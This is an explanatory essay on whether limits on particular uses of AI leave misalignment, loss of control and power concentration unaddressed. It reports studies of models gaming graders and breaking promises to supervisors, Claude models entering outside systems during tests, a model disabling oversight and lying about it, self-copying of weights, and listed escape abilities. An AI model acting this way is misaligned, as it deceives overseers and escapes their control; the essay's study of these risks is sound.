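# Whether limits on particular uses of AI leave its central risks unaddressed

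## What is use-based restraint, and what is it said to miss?

Use-based restraint is the practice of limiting artificial intelligence (AI) by forbidding particular uses while leaving people free to build the systems. A state could practise it perfectly, with an army that fields no weapon that picks its own targets, police that run no mass surveillance, and no machine that has any authority over nuclear launch. Without breaking any of these rules, its laboratories could still train a series of increasingly strong general AI systems and use them to write software, run experiments and help design their successors. The debate over limits on the use of AI is mostly about how much safer such restraint makes that state's citizens and neighbours.

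Such limits come in two forms. A *use norm* is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that nobody will use AI for a given purpose. A *use rule* is a written limit of the same kind, in a law, treaty, contract or company policy. Europe already has some use rules in the EU's AI Act, which bans a number of uses as "unacceptable", as The Verge Today noted in its report on the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three research organisations launched the Call, an appeal for international prohibitions, in September 2025, just before the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Its backers want narrow bans on the gravest harms, not a general moratorium (Fast Company, 2025). They list both unacceptable uses, such as mass surveillance, and unacceptable behaviours of the systems themselves, a distinction that the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) also draws. Only the bans on uses are use-based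 restraint in the strict sense, because a prohibition on building systems that deceive people or resist shutdown binds the developer regardless of how anyone meant to use the system.

### Four targets for a rule

Lawmakers can regulate how AI is used, what a model can do, the company that builds it, or the inputs that go into it.

Massachusetts targets a use of AI by restricting how police officers may employ facial recognition, an example from the Institute for Law & AI's primer *Mapping AI Policy*. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, targeted capability. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total is called *training compute*, and lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for how able a model is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes targeting the company instead,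 with sample text that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The United States has targeted inputs since late 2022, when it first announced controls on exports of advanced AI chips.

What a rule targets is separate from how strict it is. SB 1047 selected models by a measure of their capability but did not cap that capability. It would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. An obligation of this kind, to test, report, secure or plan, is a *developer duty*. A *capability limit* goes further and forbids or caps the building of systems above some level of general ability. Some researchers have proposed something close to a capability limit, under which developers would need a licence before starting any training run above a set size. Some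 critics who say use rules fall short have developer duties in mind, while others have capability limits in mind.

LawAI argues that, in general, rules become less precise the further upstream they apply. An export control on chips slows medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work, because all three use the same chips. A rule on use can forbid one application without restricting related ones, but someone must monitor how people use the technology and be able to reach whoever breaks the rule. Courts cannot easily reach foreign governments or anonymous criminals, and LawAI says the same of autonomous AI systems.

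### Why generality matters

For a narrow system, it makes little difference whether a law restricts the use or the system itself. A face-matching program only matches faces, so a ban on police face-matching removes most of the risk of police having the program. The choice matters more for *general-purpose AI*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Nobody can list those tasks in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such systems may open up kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity that do not exist yet, and a legislature cannot ban by name an activity no one has thought of.

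Opponents of rules on models draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that no test of a model before release can anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools invented after the test. It called for continuous evaluation in the real world, modeled on the rules for consequential human activities such as driving and medicine. This is a good argument against certifying a model only once, but it does not support a list of forbidden uses, because a regulator would have to foresee the tasks to ban them, just as it would to test for them.

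### The three risks

*Misalignment* is an AI system's tendency to pursue aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but that nobody intended.

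*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It is active if the systems undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring. It is passive if people hand control over, delegating one decision after another until nobody can follow or reverse them. Misalignment makes the active kind more likely but does not guarantee it, because developers might still contain a misaligned system with enough safeguards (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*).

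*Power concentration* means that a small group gains lasting, unaccountable power through its control of advanced AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the danger includes cases where AI behaves just as its operators intend. For example, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a coup, which traditionally needs many human conspirators, might need only a few people if they had highly advanced AI.

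Definitions of these risks vary somewhat. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions of loss of control, one from the *International AI Safety Report* and a broader one from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU definition, people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the loss need not be lasting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, counts the unfair sharing of AI's benefits as part of power centralisation. The dispute over use rules is mostly about more drastic outcomes. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from a world in which no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company as much as 1%, and asks whether AI could end that spread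 of economic power.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take these dangers. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of traits that could lead to active loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The rating reflects the strength and direction of the studies, many of which used artificial set-ups, and is not an estimate of probability. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others consider such catastrophes implausible. The case for extreme power concentration rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiment. Someone who considers all three dangers negligible has no reason to worry about what use rules miss.

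### The charge

Critics' case against use-based restraint is a short argument:

1. The central risks (misalignment, loss of control and power concentration) arise from the general capability of AI systems.
2. Use rules forbid listed applications and leave general capability alone.
3. So if everyone obeyed every use rule, the central risks would remain.

The argument depends mostly on the words "arise from". They must mean that capability is enough, or nearly enough, to create the risks without any forbidden use. Hardly anyone denies the weaker claim that the risks require capable systems.

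There is a fair case that limits on use leave the risk of power concentration unaddressed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues that whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country simply by having it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, however, argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how the influence turns harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail.

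The premise is weaker for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions: systems able to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives them access and opportunity. A use rule can change the setting, and if a disaster needs all three conditions, blocking any one of them prevents it, at least in principle. But the setting includes access a system could gain for itself as well as access that people grant it.

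A stronger charge is that use rules absorb the political effort that broader limits need. Governments have limited attention to give to AI, and a signed ban on autonomous weapons may let ministers feel that they have dealt with the matter. This claim about politics has to be judged separately, because use rules could be inadequate without drawing effort away from broader limits. The nearest thing to an admission from defenders of use rules comes from Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call. In an online exchange, Segerie conceded that some red lines are pretty useless and that some might even be net negative. But the fact that a badly drawn line can do harm falls well short of showing that use rules in general crowd out better ones.

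### The reply

Defenders of use rules make three claims, and often run them together:

- Harm reaches the world through uses.
- Use norms are the only restraint within reach.
- Broader limits can grow out of use norms.

If harm always comes from some use of AI, then capability alone does not cause it, and the charge against use-based restraint rests on a false premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom LawAI quotes, make this point by arguing that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on the context.

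Someone can fully accept that limits on particular uses of AI leave large dangers in place and still support them, because they may be the best limits that powerful states will sign. Segerie made roughly this argument when he presented the Global Call to reporters. He said that nations that cannot yet agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

The claim that limits on use can grow into wider limits is a reply to the stronger charge, that they use up the effort wider limits need. The usual precedent is nuclear weapons, where a taboo on use exists alongside treaties on arsenals. A defender of use limits can be wrong about one of these claims and still keep the others. Someone can consistently think that use rules do nothing about misalignment and that governments should adopt them immediately.

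### Hammers and protocols

In American domestic politics, a different group of advocates argues against rules on developers on the grounds that harm comes through use. Perault (2025) sets out this argument at length in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the answer.

Perault wants lawmakers to treat AI as they have treated computers and the internet. No single law governs how companies build computers, he points out, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable for it. When the internet took off, American lawmakers regulated the browsers and websites that people dealt with directly, and left alone the underlying protocols, such as TCP/IP for networking, HTTP for websites and SMTP for email. Existing law on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices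 makes no exception for people who break it with AI, so he thinks governments should focus on enforcing it, for instance by training prosecutors. He argues that rules on how developers build models would not change whether a fraudster is liable, and would favour large companies, which can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance, over start-ups, which cannot.

Nine months earlier, Willison (2024) had quoted a version of this position from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who said that the maker of a general tool, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. But Howard wanted rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, whereas Perault relies mainly on existing law.

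This argument is persuasive for fraud and for intimate images shared without consent. Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the part about burdens. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to work, credit, insurance and the like. They think the bill might have covered a firm just for advertising a job on social media. Perault could fairly answer that he wants existing laws enforced and only narrow new ones added.

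The hammer analogy fits the three central risks less well, because hammers and email protocols do not have aims or make plans. The law can wait until a crime has been committed because there will be a culprit, a court strong enough to punish him, and a society still able to hold the trial. But a misaligned system may do damage that no user intended and that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, few users could have detected. After a loss of control, there may be no remedy to award. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring a case against a group that has already captured the state, and no court has that kind of power over states. Perault's essay is about consumer protection and does not discuss these cases, so it does not answer the charge that use-based restraint misses them.

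### What obedience would leave

Asking what danger each risk would still pose if everyone obeyed the rules on use helps to settle how much of the criticism is true. This sets cheating aside and so judges the rules under the conditions most favorable to them. Better enforcement cannot remove a danger that would remain even with perfect obedience. Where obedience would remove the danger, the rule still has to hold up against powerful users who would rather not obey it.

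Limits on particular uses may address AI's central risks only in part. In a state that keeps every ban, a misaligned system has no authorised access to the state's missiles, which provides some protection. But the same system may still be writing code in the laboratory that trains its successor, a use that none of the bans covers.

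## Can a rule about use reach misalignment?

A model that helps to train its successor is one of the cases behind Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the point of use is the wrong place to deal with misalignment. If a developer lets a dangerously misaligned model build new models, update old ones or watch over the company's security, they point out, the failure can spread well beyond the model where it began. Their argument against relying on use rules has four steps:

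1. Tendencies to deceive, or to pursue aims nobody intended, are likely to form while a developer is training a model, if they form at all.
2. When such a tendency does harm later, in a user's hands, it was already part of the model when the user got it.
3. Users can rarely detect the tendency or deal with it competently.
4. The users may themselves be the victims.

A rule that binds users therefore comes too late and binds the wrong people. For example, a law against using AI for blackmail binds people who set out to blackmail someone. If an AI agent blackmails its own user, nobody has used it for blackmail, and the only user the law could bind is the victim.

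The argument depends mostly on its first step, because a rule on use could reach misaligned tendencies if they came mainly from the way customers set up and instruct their models. There is more evidence now than in July 2025, when Ball and Ramakrishnan cited early experiments suggesting that a model might deceive its developers to keep them from training away its goals. They cautioned that researchers disputed whether such experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

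### One model, from training to customer

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that will mostly write software. During part of the training, the model writes programs, an automated grader tests each one, and the training process makes whatever scored well more likely in future. The company wants programs that work, but the model learns to produce whatever the grader will accept. Nobody notices the difference because the programs the grader accepts usually work.

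Next the company tests the model for honesty and safety. The model does well because those tests have graders too. Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

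Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during evaluations, with no customer involved. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The four cases are therefore better evidence of careless testing than of misaligned aims. They were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

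Meanwhile, the company's engineers have started to use the model themselves. This is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, either before releasing it or without releasing it at all. The model writes some of the code that will train the next model and checks logs of what other models have done. Some of its code passes every test but doesn't do quite what the engineers wanted.

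Then the company releases the model. A hospital group uses it to write software that calculates drug doses. A police force, an army and the staff of a nuclear command also buy access. Suppose the country has three use rules, which ban mass surveillance, weapons that pick their own targets, and AI with authority over nuclear launch, and everyone obeys them.

| Stage | Weapons ban | Surveillance ban | Launch-authority rule |
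|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Testing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Internal deployment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Release | Limits what the company may sell to armies | Limits what it may sell to police and security services | Limits what it may sell to nuclear commands |
| Customer use | Binds the army | Binds the police force | Binds the nuclear command |

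The rules apply only at the last two stages, and only to a few customers. None of the three covers the hospital, where bad code could kill patients. A weapons ban that also covered development would apply earlier, but only to a laboratory training a model to pick targets. It would not cover the company in the example, which was training a model to write software.

Developers' own risk assessments also point to the empty part of the table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that catastrophic harm from outside use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The claim covers both misalignment the company already knows about and misalignment that shows up only in some contexts. Earlier that year, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents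 working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If developers are right about where the danger lies, a ban that starts with customers targets the less likely source of catastrophic harm.

### Where the tendency comes from

The company is invented, but researchers have found the same fault in real models. They call it *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on information it has absorbed about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a well-designed grader nearly always rewards what the developers intend. When it does, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues what the developers intend.

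Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, got round this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believed. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-score training in the example. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One version's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. The other version's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed how AI models behave, so neither version had an example to imitate.

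The researchers then put each version in a situation where it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its coding task. They measured reward-seeking as a difference between two rates:

gap = (rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing) − (rate of broken promises when the grader rewards honesty)

A model indifferent to both the grader and the leadership would have a gap of about zero, and a model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The gap grew from 16 percentage points (40% versus 24%) in the copy from early in training to 78 points (87% versus 9%) in the late copy.

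The late copy broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% does not reflect dishonesty that they taught. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. Because the leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, the late copy usually went against the leadership both when it lied and when it kept its word. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was again small early in training and large late.

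Højmark and colleagues also ran a version with nothing at stake. They invented preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and assigned opposing ones to two of four parties at a time: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Covering three style choices, six pairs and two directions required 36 retrained models for each of four points in the training run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to favour the grader's preference grew as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little. This helps rule out the possibility that the models had merely become better at absorbing documents, which should have shifted the results for every pair. On two of the four main tests, however, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

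They had first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained in a way that led the models to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. Compared with the original models, the average pull towards the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

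It is unclear how far these findings generalise. The o3 evidence comes from one training run, the tasks were short, and the copies lacked the safety training that companies normally add. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports trying the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous, since the model might not be a reward-seeker or might not have absorbed the invented documents. So reward-seeking may be common in models trained this way, or it may depend on details of the training that differ between companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's first step requires only that an unintended aim can form and strengthen inside a laboratory before any customer is involved, and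 the o3 experiment is good evidence of that.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a theory of why this happens. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If a model is trained on a hundred kinds of task in equal shares, a trick that works on one kind gets reinforced about one time in a hundred, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward on all of them. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning wins out if training is varied enough, and the rarer the reasoning is at the start,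 the more variety this takes.

If this is right, it strengthens the critics' claim that misalignment arises from general capability. Developers vary the training tasks because they want a general system, and that variety would also push the system towards an aim they do not want. The o3 experiment fits the prediction but does not confirm it, because it compared stages of one run rather than runs with more and less varied tasks. Reward-seeking also differs from an ambition to escape human control, and a model that only seeks reward might be fairly easy to manage as long as someone competent grades its work.

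### Low risk, for the time being

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

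Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

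This supports the charge against use rules, but mostly for future systems. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do enough damage, the margin of safety shrinks as models improve, and bans on weapons or surveillance do nothing to slow that. A critic who says that use rules leave a catastrophic risk from misalignment unaddressed today goes further than METR's reviewers did.

There are some signs that the margin is shrinking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models that Anthropic deployed in summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". By July 2026 the company was calling the risk "low". The two reports cover different sets of models, so the change in wording does not measure a change in risk. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more specific.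 It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A misaligned model would need that ability to shape its successors, and a company would use it in internal deployment.

A company worried by a model's abilities might decide to keep it for internal use only. This precaution could put the model beyond the reach of a use rule. If the company in the example never released its model, the last two rows of the table would no longer apply, and none of the three bans would cover it, even though the model would still be writing code for its successor.

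### Is the danger real enough to matter?

A sceptic can accept that odd tendencies form in training and still doubt that they will ever cause serious harm. The best support for this doubt is an evidence review published in October 2026, in which Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control only "weakly plausible" based on the experiments so far.

They began with published accounts of how AI systems might escape control, and took from them eight properties that such a system would need or benefit from. They then carried out a scoping review, a survey meant to map a field, of recent experiments on those properties, choosing studies partly for their influence on debates about AI safety. For each study they asked whether it measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Three authors answered separately, and the majority decided.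 If a study failed on any of the three questions, they called it "speculative". Otherwise they rated its finding plausible or implausible, depending on the result, adding "weakly" if most marks were cautionary and "highly" if most were good.

No property was rated "highly plausible". Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, and was rated weakly plausible. Reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) received the same rating, based on two studies. Agency, persuasion, self-preservation and the learning of unintended goals were also rated weakly plausible. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. *Situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and the situation it is in, was rated weakly implausible.

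That last verdict bears on reward-seeking, since a model that does not know it is being trained or tested has no grader to think about. But Uuk and colleagues say this result was the most sensitive to how they scored the studies, and that existing tests cannot easily separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The o3 copies also provide some evidence against the verdict. Højmark and colleagues found that the copies wrote explicitly about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, on tests designed to elicit this.

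The review selected studies partly for their influence. Striking demonstrations of bad behaviour attract more attention than null results, so the selection probably leaned towards alarming findings. The review still found the evidence weak, which makes that finding more telling. However, Uuk and colleagues note that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties, which limits how strong the evidence can ever get. A company should not, for example, let a model try to copy itself across the open internet to see whether it can. Uuk and colleagues also recommend continued investment in evaluation, and warn against both dismissing the risk and short-term alarm.

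Weak evidence that misalignment is dangerous is not much of an argument for use rules. It bears on how large the danger is, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about where the danger starts. If misalignment turns out to be harmless, use rules will have missed very little, but they will not be the reason people were unharmed.

### What a use rule can still do

Rules about use are better at limiting the damage a misaligned system can do than at correcting the misalignment. The model in the example will produce flawed work wherever its customers use it. That would be a nuisance in a scheduling program, but it could kill people in a weapon that picks its own targets. The weapons ban doesn't change the model, but it removes one of the uses where the flaw would be deadliest. How much a society could achieve by restricting AI's uses in general is a larger question, and the incidents during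 testing show that a model may reach systems that nobody meant to give it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's third step, that users can rarely detect the problem, is also too strong for ordinary failures. Suppose the law let the hospital run AI-written dosing software only after an independent engineer had checked it. The engineer could catch a wrong dose without knowing anything about the model's aims. Such a rule would prevent real harm, whether the model was misaligned or had simply made a mistake.

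Such a rule would work less well on the failures that worry critics most. Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking goes wrong where oversight is absent or flawed, and that it can look like good behaviour everywhere else. A reward-seeking model would treat the hospital's inspection as another grader, so it may well write careful code where the inspector looks and cut corners elsewhere.

Rules on use can also put pressure on developers through their customers. If hospitals may use only models with a good record under independent checks, a company that wants to sell to hospitals has a reason to train its models differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on use affect the companies that build models, but they consider this a drawback because the paperwork deters customers from adopting AI. The pressure depends on sales, so it is weakest on models that a company keeps for itself.

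Ball and Ramakrishnan largely accept the defenders' point that safety depends on context. They write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model, and they do not rule out rules on use in particular settings. But they add that developers build and run most of those systems for the most powerful models, so they want the law to put duties on the developers themselves, including for work a model does before it has any customers.

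## Does keeping AI away from weapons and launch decisions prevent loss of control?

A society that cannot yet train models with trustworthy aims might still deny them the means to do much harm. A program in a data centre cannot fire a missile or open a dam without a connection to the machinery, a password, or a person willing to do what it suggests. If people guard these routes well enough, they may be able to live safely with models they do not fully trust.

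The fullest statement of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They describe loss of control as a two-step process in which capability brings a system power, and power then puts it beyond control. They argue that people who fear superintelligence see no way to block the first step and so concentrate on giving powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want instead to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

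Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from older kinds of engineering. Under the cybersecurity principle of *least privilege*, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a preset limit. Designers can also make actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with consequential decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws or stole to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before they gave it anything important to do.

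One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to know a model's goals. Withholding a password, for example, works against a misaligned model, a faulty model or a human thief.

But the argument supports guarding outlets in general, and bans on autonomous weapons and on AI launch authority cover only two of them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. The two bans would therefore fill a gap in their scheme, which would still have to protect everything else. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are often poorly defended. They were writing about human attackers, who can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but an AI system acting on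 its own would not have to wait either.

Gradual promotion also works badly on a reward-seeking model, which may behave well wherever someone is grading it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle during and after training, with AI's help. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes their view that control without alignment is enough.

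Much of this disagreement is about how much more capable AI systems will become than the people guarding them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for instance, that it will do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, an AI kept away from weapons could still reach them by persuading anyone who has access.

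### What an escape would take

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven abilities of an AI system that could matter in an active loss of control: acting and planning autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what people believe, understanding its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself. It adds that hacking could help a system stop others from regaining control. Money would also help, since a system could use it to rent computers or pay people. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

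None of these is specifically a military ability, and developers have commercial reasons to build most of them.

| Ability | How it could help a system escape | Permitted work that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Carrying out a plan over weeks | Running a software project |
| Hacking | Breaking into other computers | Finding flaws in a company's own software |
| Persuasion | Getting someone to grant access | Sales and fundraising |
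| Copying itself | Surviving a shutdown | Moving programs between cloud servers |
| Acquiring money | Renting computers, paying helpers | Trading and purchasing |

Training may produce a system that evades oversight, even though few customers want one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when developers penalise such behaviour, models may learn to get past the monitoring instead of doing what the developers intended.

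Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting models on the grounds that harm depends on context. For example, a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam, and defenders need models that can find security flaws. These examples also suggest that a weapons ban would leave a country's models with most of the capabilities an escaping system would need.

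Models had only some of these abilities when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February. In one laboratory study, a model that researchers had told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In at least one study, a model copied files it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud computing account, and they lost track of long tasks. The report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

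That evidence is now almost a year old. The length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate it would have roughly tripled between January and December 2026. On hacking, the Claude incidents of 2026 showed that a model can reach other people's computers during permitted work, even when it is not trying to escape.

A system could also escape without using weapons or violence. If it copied itself onto thousands of rented servers and paid for them by doing online work, people might be unable to regain control of it. A weapons ban would limit the damage such a system could do but would not make its escape much less likely.

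Even the ban's limit on damage depends on how a state carries it out. A rule that forbids officials to give an AI system launch authority does not stop a system from taking it. A state that complies by disconnecting its launch controls from every outside network also gains some protection against a break-in, but it gains much less if it only leaves a permission turned off in the software.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a better way to decide which outlets to guard. It names three features of a setting that affect the risk:

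- criticality, or how much depends on the processes the system can affect
- access, such as an internet connection or cloud computing
- permissions, such as authority to run code or make payments

An AI agent that manages cloud servers works in a less critical setting than nuclear command, but it has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Few people would think of banning such an agent. Governments could instead write rules on access and permissions for jobs like that one, which would also be limits on use. These rules would slow down ordinary profitable work more than a weapons ban would, and companies under competitive pressure would want to loosen them.

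### Control that people give away

Keeping AI away from weapons and launch decisions assumes that people want to keep control. In a passive loss of control, people hand control to AI systems, usually for good reasons, and no system has to deceive or hack anyone.

A ban on AI in weapons and launch decisions would not stop a city from gradually losing control of its civilian services to AI. The city might start by letting an AI system schedule its buses. The trial goes well, so over the next fifteen years the city delegates building permits, hospital rotas, safety inspections and finally the draft budget. Each time, the AI does the job better than the staff did, and officials keep the power to take the job back. By the end, the people who knew how to do the work by hand have retired, the budget system relies on forecasts from the other systems, and nobody knows what would happen if the city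 switched one of them off. Officials could have reversed any of these decisions in the year they made it, but fifteen years later they may not be able to reverse them all.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could gradually lose influence over its economies and governments. Both have served people partly because they could not run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work and more of the thinking, people lose the influence that came from being needed. They can still vote and choose what to buy, but these choices have less effect. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. The paper concludes that present trends and incentives could lead to an existential catastrophe without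 any single breakthrough in AI or any openly hostile system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event. Such a process is hard to prohibit because a use rule has to name an act, and here each act is harmless or even beneficial. A ban on autonomous weapons would keep the state dependent on soldiers, but every other change the argument describes could still happen.

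*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a large assumption, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and public tolerance, and a society in which most people were losing income and influence might stop supplying them. The objection makes complete disempowerment less certain, but the city would still depend on the systems it already had if progress stopped.

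Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical. They consider slowly accumulating harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They accept that organisations will always be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect the safety risks to discourage organisations from giving up too much control, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This may well restrain companies whose AI is unreliable, but officials in the city kept delegating because the systems worked well.

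### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about delegation in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

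Rivals objected to the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation and now works at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

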